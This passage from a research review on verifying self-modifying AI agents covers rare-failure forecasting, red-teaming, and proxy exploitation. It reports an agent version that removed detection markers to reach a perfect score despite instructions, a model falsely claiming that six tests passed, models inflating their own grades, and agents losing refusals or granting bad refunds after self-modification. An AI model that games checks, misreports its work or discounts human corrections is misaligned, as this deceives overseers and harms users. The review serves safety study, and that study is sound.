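5. To forecast the worst query among *n*, the tester extends the line to *S* = 1/*n*, reads off the score and converts it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. This means that −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

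Suppose nothing goes wrong in a made-up test, but 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by 2/3, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold steps at the same rate take it to −2.67 and then −1.78, so in a much larger deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst query should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

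The worst query isn't the only quantity that matters. If a model receives *n* queries and answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the elicitation probability of query *i*. With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of only 1 in 100,000, this is 63%. Jones and colleagues call it the aggregate risk and forecast it from the same fitted line. They also forecast what share of queries will exceed some threshold, for instance the share that elicits the behaviour more than half the time.

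To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small batches of the queries to predict the worst result in batches of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error across all settings to 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Forecasting too low is usually the worse mistake in a safety test, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that uses only the highest scores.

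The forecasts also worked for behaviour more relevant to self-modifying agents. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no set of instructions in the small batch had led to a bad choice, which is the case a developer would care about, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18. Choosing an answer may also differ from acting on it.

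The method works only if test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that users find new uses for it. The small test batch must also be large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. With only ten points, a few unusual queries can tilt the line. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, so a forecast for billions of queries extrapolates beyond what they could verify.

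For a self-modified agent, this extrapolation also requires the dangerous situations to lie at the end of a continuous range, with milder versions of the problem showing up in the test. I think this matters more than the noise in the fit. If an agent destroys data only when a folder name contains an unusual character, and is otherwise safe, the ten highest scores in an ordinary batch and the line through them have nothing to do with the fault. Elicitation probabilities are also much harder to measure for agents. An agent can destroy a folder through many different sequences of commands, so there is no single output whose probability a computer can look up, and repeating a long task thousands of times takes a lot of computation.

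### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

The network's activations are another source of information. A language model computes its answer in layers, and activations are the numbers that each layer passes on. They vary from input to input even when the output doesn't. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines whether activations can help estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a sample.

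The experiments used very small models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code that end in a colon. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The researchers found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was then allowed 65,536 runs. If the token never ranked first in that many random runs, the rule of three would only show that its probability was below about 1 in 22,000.

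Their main method that uses activations, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, has four steps:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives *n*² artificial sets of activations.
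4. Count the share of these for which the target token comes out on top.

Suppose, for example, that the output requires two unusual conditions at once, each of which holds in 1 input out of 10,000. If they are independent, both hold in 1 input out of 100 million, and a sample of 65,536 will almost certainly contain no such input. But it will contain about six or seven examples of each condition separately, and combining them produces cases where both hold. The split ensures only that the two parts are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence, so the estimate will be too low if the conditions tend to occur together and too high if they exclude each other.

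In the tests, this method beat plain sampling but lost to two methods that search for inputs producing the target token. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue it, since an estimate of this kind needs no example of the failure. They illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. No feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen code, but it's easy to estimate how often that code appears by treating the output as random.

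Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data to test a method that approaches the rare event in stages. They fit a probability distribution to the activations and draw samples from it. They keep the samples closest to producing the target token, replace the rest with slightly altered copies of those, raise the threshold and repeat. The estimate is the product of the shares that met the threshold at each stage. For example, eight stages in which 1 in 10 samples meet the threshold give an estimate of 1 in 100 million.

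Searches for inputs often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. The staged method was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates varied more, and some were far too low because the fitted distribution did not match the real activations. The best method therefore depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. A verifier that guards against catastrophe might reasonably use the method that tends to overestimate, even though it would then sometimes reject a safe candidate.

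These methods are not ready for use on an agent. The event in both papers is a single token, and Wu and Hilton note that the behaviours people worry about involve long chains of output or interaction with the world. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where they did this work, has since turned to simpler networks. Its stated goal for 2025, in *Competing with sampling*, was to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress for wide, untrained networks with random weights.

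### Searching for failures on purpose

A tester can also search for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random, which is called red-teaming. The practice predates language models. Jones and colleagues cite work by Uesato and colleagues (2018) on detecting rare failures in autonomous driving. For language models, the searcher may be a person, another language model that writes attacks, or a program that changes a prompt word by word to make the bad output more likely.

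A search for dangerous behavior needs to succeed only once to show that the danger exists. If it finds a folder name that makes the candidate destroy data, the verifier can repeat the test, confirm the result and reject the candidate, however strange the search method was. But the result doesn't show how often the candidate would fail in use, because the search was looking for dangerous situations. One user in a thousand might have such a folder, or nobody might.

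To get from a search to a rate, one has to know how much more often the search tries each situation than it occurs in use. This is the idea of importance sampling. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the search, each failure counts with weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a search tries certain risky situations 1,000 times as often as they occur in use, and 100 of its 1,000 tests fail. To correct for this, each failure gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated failure rate in use is (100 × 0.001) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Measuring that rate without the search would take hundreds of thousands of tests.

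The estimate goes wrong if the search rarely tries another kind of failure. Usually that failure doesn't appear and the estimate is too low, but occasionally it appears once with an enormous weight and makes the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the search produces many failures.

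Reichherzer and colleagues report some of the best recent results, from a search that changes the model instead of the input. They start with two versions of a model, an older one and one with extra training that makes a certain failure rarer. They then construct a series of artificial models in which the probability of each next token is proportional to

$$p_{\text{old}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

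The artificial model matches the new version at α = −1 and the old one at α = 0. Higher values move it past the old version, in the direction opposite to the training. If the old version writes an insecure token 1 time in 1,000 and the new one 1 time in 4,000, the artificial model writes it about 20% of the time at α = 4.

Their method has three steps. The first is to compare outputs at various values of α with the old version's outputs, without checking any for failures, to find a value where failures should be common but not close to universal. The second is to check 1,024 outputs at that value for failures. In their main example, 124 failed. The third is to use the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with α, then extend a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the two real versions.

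Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. The worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. Reweighting the same outputs by importance sampling worked well when the failure had only one form. On one task where the artificial model rarely wrote the failures that mattered, the importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, while the estimate from the straight line was off by 31%.

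Reichherzer and colleagues tested one model with 8 billion weights on short pieces of code, and the line may not stay straight in other cases. The method also requires a change that affects how often the failure occurs. It suits a verifier checking how well a safety update worked, but it is less suited to the data-destroying candidate, because a change made to solve more tasks may have no simple relation to the damage it causes, and someone has to name the failure before the method can measure it.

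### When a search finds nothing

If a thousand tests drawn at random from the situations that occur in use show no dangerous behavior, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of that behavior in use, with 95% confidence. A determined attacker's failure to trigger the behavior in a thousand attempts is often stronger evidence of safety, but it doesn't give a limit by itself, because the situations the attacker tries differ from those that occur in use.

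A search for failures can bound the failure rate in ordinary use if we assume that the search lands on dangerous situations at least *k* times as often as ordinary use does. After *n* independent clean attempts, the failure rate in the search is below about 3/*n*, so the rate in use is below about 3/(*kn*). With *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 1,000, that is 3 in a million. But nobody can measure *k* for a kind of failure that nobody has seen. It may be below 1 if the search concentrates on the wrong situations, for example on trick questions when the real danger is an unusual folder name. Jones and colleagues similarly note that methods that optimise for failures can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by attacking the wrong part of the system or getting stuck before they reach the worst case.

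In an extreme case, a model might behave badly only when its input contains a particular 20-character password. Random tests won't find the password, and neither will most searches. The failure rate in ordinary use is close to zero, but anyone who knows the password can cause the failure every time.

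## How can a high score stop meaning what it was meant to mean?

Every method for finding rare failures depends on the verifier recognising a failure when one occurs. In practice the verifier relies on a proxy, such as the share of automatic checks that code passes. If a candidate raises its proxy score without improving what the proxy is meant to measure, it also passes further tests of the same kind, so those tests don't expose the problem.

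### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent that Zhang and colleagues built, is a good example because its score worked well in one experiment and failed in another. Only the program around the language model changes, and the model's weights stay fixed. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of past versions. It favours versions with high scores and few working descendants, but every version has some chance.
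2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The system tests the new version on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The score therefore affects how often the system builds new versions from an existing one, not whether it keeps that version. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score at first, so a rule requiring every change to raise the score would have rejected them.

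After 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, the best version solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first version. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a separate set of tasks in several programming languages, up from 14.2%, so the score did track a real skill. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in these agents, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could make the problem worse over successive generations.

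In another experiment, the system's goal was instead to modify the agent so that it stopped making up tool calls and their results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, sometimes writes out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool, when its input gets very long. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

To detect false claims of tool use, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log next to the tool's name, input and result whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version worked on three tasks. On each task it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitated calls and, once it had avoided them, up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the three-task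 average, so the maximum was 2.

Two versions stood out in 150 iterations. Version 96 scored 1.67 with real countermeasures, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the output if the tool had not run. Version 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could not catch them without the markers.

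Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agent while it edited itself. They report that this kind of exploitation happened more often when the agent could see the functions, but they give no figures. Hiding them seems to have helped, but it didn't prevent version 114.

One reason may be that an agent can break a detector without knowing how it works. The edit carries the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which reads like ordinary tidying. Whatever led the model to make the edit, the selection rule rewarded it as it would have rewarded a real repair. Protecting the scoring program, as Wu and colleagues require, would not have been enough, because version 114 changed the log that the detector read and not the detector itself.

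### Systems that grade themselves

A system has even more control over its score if it grades its own work. Manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task is called "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) first shows when wireheading earns more reward than doing the task.

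Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, manipulation always yields 1, and honest work yields at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, with γ below 1. Manipulating at every step gives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. Working honestly for one step and manipulating afterwards gives at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − *r*. A system that maximises this reward will therefore manipulate at every step, whatever the value of γ. The advantage is largest on tasks the system does badly.

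They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: summarising news articles, single-digit arithmetic, and judging whether a film review was positive. In each of 500 rounds the model produced an answer and received a reward, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to make well-rewarded output more likely. There were three conditions:

- The reward was the quality of the answer by an outside measure.
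- The model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside measure.
- The model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama's grades of its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' quality, by an outside measure, stayed near 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward and Llama did not grade itself, quality was about 0.20, so self-grading had made the summaries worse as well as the grades less accurate. The average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Some of this gap was overconfidence, because Llama's grades for summaries were about 0.55 too high even when they did not affect the reward.

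A model can exploit the grade and still do the task. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades, so the rising reward alone could not have shown how much of the increase came from better work. These are small models, and giving oneself full marks is about the simplest manipulation possible. But the comparison still isolates the cause, because the two conditions with self-grading differed only in whether the grade counted.

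### When can a proxy not be exploited?

Let *V*(*s*) stand for how good a version *s* really is, and *U*(*s*) for its value on the proxy. A proxy failure is a move from an incumbent *s* to a candidate *c* for which

$$U(c) > U(s) \quad\text{and}\quad V(c) < V(s)$$

Such a move can exist even if *U* and *V* rise and fall together across all the versions that anyone has looked at. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about this. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

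In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe from exploitation, meaning that no change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true value. They judge each way of behaving, including ones that choose actions partly at random, by its average reward. Suppose a system can behave in any such way, or at least in any way close enough to some starting point. Then the proxy is safe only if it ranks every pair of behaviours exactly as the true value does, except in cases where the proxy or the true value is the same for everything the system might do.

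An average reward is a weighted sum of how often each outcome occurs, so a proxy with the wrong weights can rise while the true value falls. Suppose the true value of a coding agent is the share of tasks it solves minus 1,000 times the share in which it destroys data. Only a proxy with a penalty of exactly 1,000 avoids rewarding some changes that lower the true value. If the penalty is 500, a candidate that solves 7 more tasks in 100 and destroys data in 1 more task in 10,000 gains 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 on the proxy, but its true value changes by 0.07 − 0.10 = −0.03. If the penalty is 2,000, the error runs in the opposite direction, and a candidate that solves 15 fewer tasks in 100 and destroys data in 1 fewer task in 10,000 gains 0.05 on the proxy but loses 0.05 in true value.

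The weights of the proxy and the weights of the true value can each be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction that improves that measure fastest. Unless the two arrows point the same way, some small changes in behaviour raise the proxy and lower the true value, and a system free to change its behaviour slightly in any direction can make them.

The theorem shows only that a harmful move exists, not that a search will find it or that much value would be lost. It also doesn't hold if the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, because an imperfect proxy can then be safe. A verifier that compares one incumbent with five candidates may be in that position. But an agent that can write any program has too many options for anyone to check that the proxy ranks them all correctly.

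Even a nearly correct proxy can be dangerous to optimise. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies proxies learned from examples, which are commonly used to train language models towards what people prefer. If a proxy's average error on the data is low enough, the behaviour that maximises the proxy is guaranteed to be close to the best. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are data distributions on which a proxy can be that accurate and still lead to very bad behaviour when a system optimises it.

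Suppose a system could misbehave in 1,000 ways that have no situations in common. Whatever data the developer collects, at least one of these ways makes up no more than a thousandth of it. A proxy that scores behaviour from 0 to 1 could give that misbehaviour full marks, score everything else correctly and still have an average error of at most 0.001. Optimisation then pushes the system towards that misbehaviour, which can go from at most a thousandth of the data to everything the system does. A system that gains new abilities can misbehave in more ways, so the same data covers each of them more thinly.

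### One model, three results

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than any difference between versions. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%.

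Suppose a model cheats on some of the longer tasks. To use made-up numbers, an evaluator might estimate its time horizon at 10 hours when counting cheated tasks as failures, 70 hours when leaving them out, and 240 hours when counting them as successes.

The highest of these results is 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. None of the scoring rules is entirely correct. Counting a task as a failure because the model cheated can understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. A verifier that counted cheating as success when choosing between versions would favour the one that cheats more often, as long as the cheating succeeds.

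### Choosing the best of many

Even a perfect proxy overstates the quality of a version if the verifier picked that version for its score. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and each solves 80% of tasks. The verifier tests each one on 400 tasks of its own. Luck then moves each score by a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The verifier will therefore give the winner a score of about 0.85, which is about 0.05 too high, although the winner is no better than the other 99. Each score is right on average, and the error comes from looking only at the highest one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

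| Equally good candidates | Average overrating of the winner, 400 tasks each | Average overrating of the winner, 10,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.077 | 0.015 |

The error grows slowly as candidates are added and shrinks as each candidate is tested on more tasks. If all the candidates work on the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises every score together and doesn't affect who wins, so the winner's apparent lead is less inflated.

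The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot look like a case of this. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. On 50 tasks, a score of about 31% has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points from chance alone, so choosing the best of several dozen agents could easily account for a drop of 7 points. Some of the drop may also come from the agents adapting to those 50 tasks, since they read their own logs.

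Selection still works when the candidates' true success rates differ. Suppose those rates also have a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.028, and the highest of 100 scores is typically about 0.07 above the mean. On average, half of that lead is luck, so the winner's true success rate is about 0.035 above the average candidate's.

### Errors in the proxy

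A candidate's measured score can be split into three parts:

$$\text{score}(c) = V(c) + B(c) + N(c)$$

*V* is the true value, *B* is the proxy's error (the difference between what the tests reward on average and what people want), and *N* is the luck of the particular test. Selecting the highest score favours a high *B* in the same way as a high *N*. When the verifier adds more tasks, *N* shrinks but *B* stays the same size.

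How much harm this does depends on the tail of the distribution of *B*, which determines how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose *V* and *B* are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate with a score of 10 then probably has both a high value and a high error, because a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. The best of a million candidates would score about 6.9, of which about 3.4 would be real value. Selecting on a bad proxy still finds good candidates when its errors follow this distribution.

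Suppose instead that *B* has a heavy tail, so that an error larger than *x* occurs with probability 1/*x*². An error above 10 occurs in 1 candidate out of 100, while a value above 5 still occurs in only about 1 out of 3.5 million. A candidate that scores 10 almost always has a large error and an ordinary value. Among a million candidates, the largest error is around 1,000 or more, so the candidate with that error wins, whatever its value. As the number of candidates grows, the winner eventually becomes no better on average than one picked at random.

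Developers often try to limit this kind of damage by penalising a new model for moving too far from the old one. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty doesn't help if the errors in the reward have a heavy enough tail. A model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the old model and being no more useful.

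The same made-up distribution shows why. Outputs with an error above a million have a probability of 1 in a trillion (10<sup>−12</sup>) under the old model. Suppose the new model raises this to 1% and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10,000. The KL divergence is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-12}} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1 - 10^{-12}} \approx 0.22$$

which is tiny in comparison with the reward. Because of the logarithm, making an output a million times as likely adds little to the penalty, whereas the reward grows with the full size of the error.

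Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of several reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The errors were consistent with light tails. When tails are light, weakening the penalty can make the model more useful. They caution that future sources of reward may differ.

Most tests of coding agents give scores between 0 and 1, so the error in a score can't grow without limit. But a similar problem arises if a few candidates find a way to get full marks. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 gets a perfect score through an exploit, while honest candidates score around 0.8. An exploiting candidate gets the highest score whenever the search includes one, and the chance of that is about 10% in a search through 100 candidates and more than 99% in a search through 5,000. In the experiment with the markers, 150 iterations were enough for this to happen.

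### How much selection can the evidence support?

A self-modifying system may select modifications thousands of times, often using evidence that earlier versions have already used. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when good performance on such evidence still predicts good performance on new cases from the same source. Their answer depends on capacity, meaning how many different patterns of answers a family of rules can produce.

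The standard measure of capacity for a family of yes-or-no rules is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The family of rules that label every number above some threshold "yes" and all others "no" has a VC dimension of 1. It can give either label to a single number, but none of its rules can label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". The family of all possible rules has an infinite VC dimension. For any set of evidence, it contains a rule that fits the evidence perfectly and is wrong about everything else.

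Let 𝓗<sub>reach</sub> be the collection of all families of rules that the system could arrive at through modifications that its own acceptance rule would allow. The central theorem states that evidence can support learning, whatever the distribution of situations, if and only if

$$\text{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}} H\Big) \le K$$

for some finite *K*. The union sign means that all the rules from all these families count together.

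If the limit holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate measured on *n* random cases is close to the true error rate for every reachable rule at once. The difference is at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *c* is a constant. With *c* = 1, δ = 5%, *K* = 10 and 1,000 cases, the difference is at most about 0.11. If self-modification raises *K* to 1,000, the limit becomes 1, which is useless for an error rate between 0 and 1, and about 77,000 cases would be needed to bring it back to 0.11. If no finite *K* exists, then for any number of cases there is some distribution on which a reachable rule fits the evidence and fails on new cases.

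The limit has to apply to the union of all the families the agent could reach. The first version of the paper stated it for each family separately, which is not enough, and a later version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects this. A family that contains only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, so if every version of an agent is one fixed program, every family has dimension 0. But the programs the agent could have become may together have an infinite dimension. There has to be enough evidence for all the versions the agent could have chosen, including those it never tried.

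Wang and colleagues also show how ordinary selection can push a system across the line. Suppose the system's utility includes even a small bonus for capacity, and a modification is always available that adds capacity and fits the current evidence at least as well. Each such modification raises the utility, so the system keeps accepting them without limit. Without the bonus, crossing the line is still possible but no longer inevitable.

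The proposed remedy is a gate with two conditions. The new version must come from a family with a capacity limit fixed in advance, and its error on a separate validation set must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest difference between measured and true error that the capacity limit allows, and τ is a margin. In the worst case, the validation set understates the new version's error by ε and overstates the incumbent's by ε, which still leaves a real improvement of at least τ. The gate can therefore accept only a limited number of modifications, at most 15 if the error starts at 20%, cannot fall below 5%, and τ is 1 percentage point. The system can reuse the same validation set each time, provided that nobody used it to choose the capacity limit, ε or τ.

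The 2025 version tests this in a small simulation. A system learned to give yes-or-no labels, 35% of which the researchers had flipped at random, and it could modify itself by using polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30. It had 150 cases for training and 60 for validation. When the system accepted every increase in capacity that didn't raise its training error, it kept modifying itself, and its error on 1,000 new cases rose. With the two-condition gate, it accepted a few early modifications and then stopped, and its error on the new cases was lower. The capacity limit was 31 and the highest degree was 30, so the validation margin may have contributed more to this result than the limit did. A second simulation capped the total amount of training instead of the capacity, and the researchers report that it also supports the theory. The later version contains no experiments.

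The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution of situations, so it does not show that a system with unlimited capacity will fail in practice. Large neural networks often generalise well on real data, although their capacity far exceeds what the evidence could support in the worst case. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that this success offers no general guarantee once a system can keep changing the family of rules it chooses from. Applying the gate to a real agent would also require a computable upper limit on the joint capacity of its weights, code and tools, and they describe finding one as an open problem. The theorem also assumes that cases are independent and come from a fixed distribution, but an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next.

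### Fresh tests and wrong measures

A verifier can remove the part of the problem that comes from luck by testing the winner again on new tasks. The winner that scored 0.85 in the example above will score 0.80 on average on 400 new tasks, so the verifier will see that it has gained nothing. This is why most statistical certificates are based on fresh evidence.

In the formula above, a fresh test draws a new *N* but leaves *B* unchanged. Version 114 would probably score 2.0 on any new set of tasks, because its logs would contain no markers on those tasks either. A model that gives itself full marks for every summary will also do so for new articles. A verifier with a million fresh tasks would therefore measure these scores very precisely and still adopt the wrong version.

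Fresh tasks help if an exploit depends on particular tasks. For example, an agent that has memorised the answers to 50 problems will do badly on new ones. Zhang and colleagues cite their agents' good results on a second benchmark as evidence that the agents had learned a general skill. Those results are good evidence against memorisation, but both benchmarks score code by whether it passes tests, so an agent that had learned to write working code with security holes would do well on both.

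To find errors in the measure, the verifier needs another measure that goes wrong in different ways, such as people reading some of the logs. A small sample may be enough to find a common exploit. If tasks score 0 or 1 and an exploit raises the average by 0.10, it must occur in at least 10% of tasks. Someone who reads 30 randomly chosen logs then has about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once, provided they would recognise it. The same sample will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. If the verifier then selects among thousands of versions by how their logs look to a reader, the reader's judgement becomes a proxy too.

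Some of what people want from a self-modifying system may not show in its current behaviour. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that such a system must also stay "teachable", meaning able to learn from later corrections. They give the example of a system that learns from task rewards and human corrections, and gradually modifies itself to give the corrections less weight. Its test results can stay the same or improve while each new correction changes it less. A verifier could look for this by giving the same batch of corrections to the versions before and after a modification and comparing how much each one changes. The evidence so far is theory and a small study on synthetic data, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown the effect in a deployed system.

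## What has been observed in agents that modify themselves?

A score can measure a task correctly and still omit other behavior people want, such as refusing harmful requests. Several groups have tested agents before and after self-modification to see whether the agents lost such behavior.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-modification that leads to unintended and harmful results "misevolution". They tested systems that change their model's weights, their memory, their tools or their workflow (the sequence of steps for each task). Only the workflow system picks the best of several versions by score. The others use their own past work to train the model, add memories or build tools. But task scores rose in nearly every case where the researchers report them, so a check that compared only those scores would have accepted nearly all of those changes.

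### Changes to the weights

Absolute Zero, one of the systems tested, trains a language model on problems that the model invents. The model proposes small programming problems and earns a reward that depends on how much it could learn from them. It also solves the problems, and a computer runs the code to check its answers. After this training, the score of a coding model with 7 billion weights rose from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of math problems and from 19.9% to 31.7% on a set of programming problems.

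Shao and colleagues gave four such models harmful requests before and after the training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points for all four. The smallest fall, 18 requests, could be chance, but on a set of more than 21,000 requests the falls were 5.7 to 9.4 points, which chance can't explain. Safety fell most when the researchers asked the two coding models for malicious programs such as viruses and ransomware. One model went from refusing 31.3% of 160 such requests to refusing 0.6%, and the other went from 32.5% to 5.0%. In a separate run with a test every ten training steps, safety declined gradually.

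*SEAgent* (2025) introduced an agent that learns to operate a computer from its own experience. A second component sets it practice tasks of increasing difficulty, and training then adjusts the agent's weights. Its success rate rose from 13.0% to 40.5% on tasks in a code editor and from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor.

Shao and colleagues tested this agent on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for agents that use computers. In some cases the user asks for something harmful, and in others the danger is in the environment, such as a phishing website. The share of cases in which the agent carried out the unsafe action (the unsafe completion rate) rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Fixed rules determine this rate, not a language model's judgement. With about 140 cases per run, the rise is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

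The benchmark has only about 14 cases in each of its ten categories, so the rate for each category is a rough estimate. The unsafe rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for CAPTCHAs. In one example, the original agent refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but the trained agent opened an image editor and did it.

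### Changes to memory

An agent can also become less cautious without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarises its past attempts as strategies and reads them before new tasks. After three rounds on 50 software problems, it solved 60% of them, up from 46%. With the same strategies loaded, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious programs, down from 99.4%. The share of these requests that succeeded by the benchmark's standard rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% were neither refused nor successful.

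The prompt's wording may have caused some of this drop. The original agent was told only that it was a helpful coding assistant. Later, it was also told to use the strategies and memories to help complete the current task, which may itself discourage refusal.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. In each of 40 cases, they gave a model six past interactions in which a bad shortcut had earned high ratings, followed by a new request. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund. In another, a user with a gunshot wound asked for help, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In one run, GPT-5 gave 14 unsafe responses out of 40 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39. Without the memories, no model gave any. The experiment shows that misleading memories can cause unsafe responses, but it doesn't measure how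 often an agent would acquire such memories.

In a simulation of 100 customer requests, the agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds on its own. The simulation may push the agent harder towards misconduct than real customers would, because the evaluator's instructions, as printed in the paper, reserve high scores for a seller who lies about a product.

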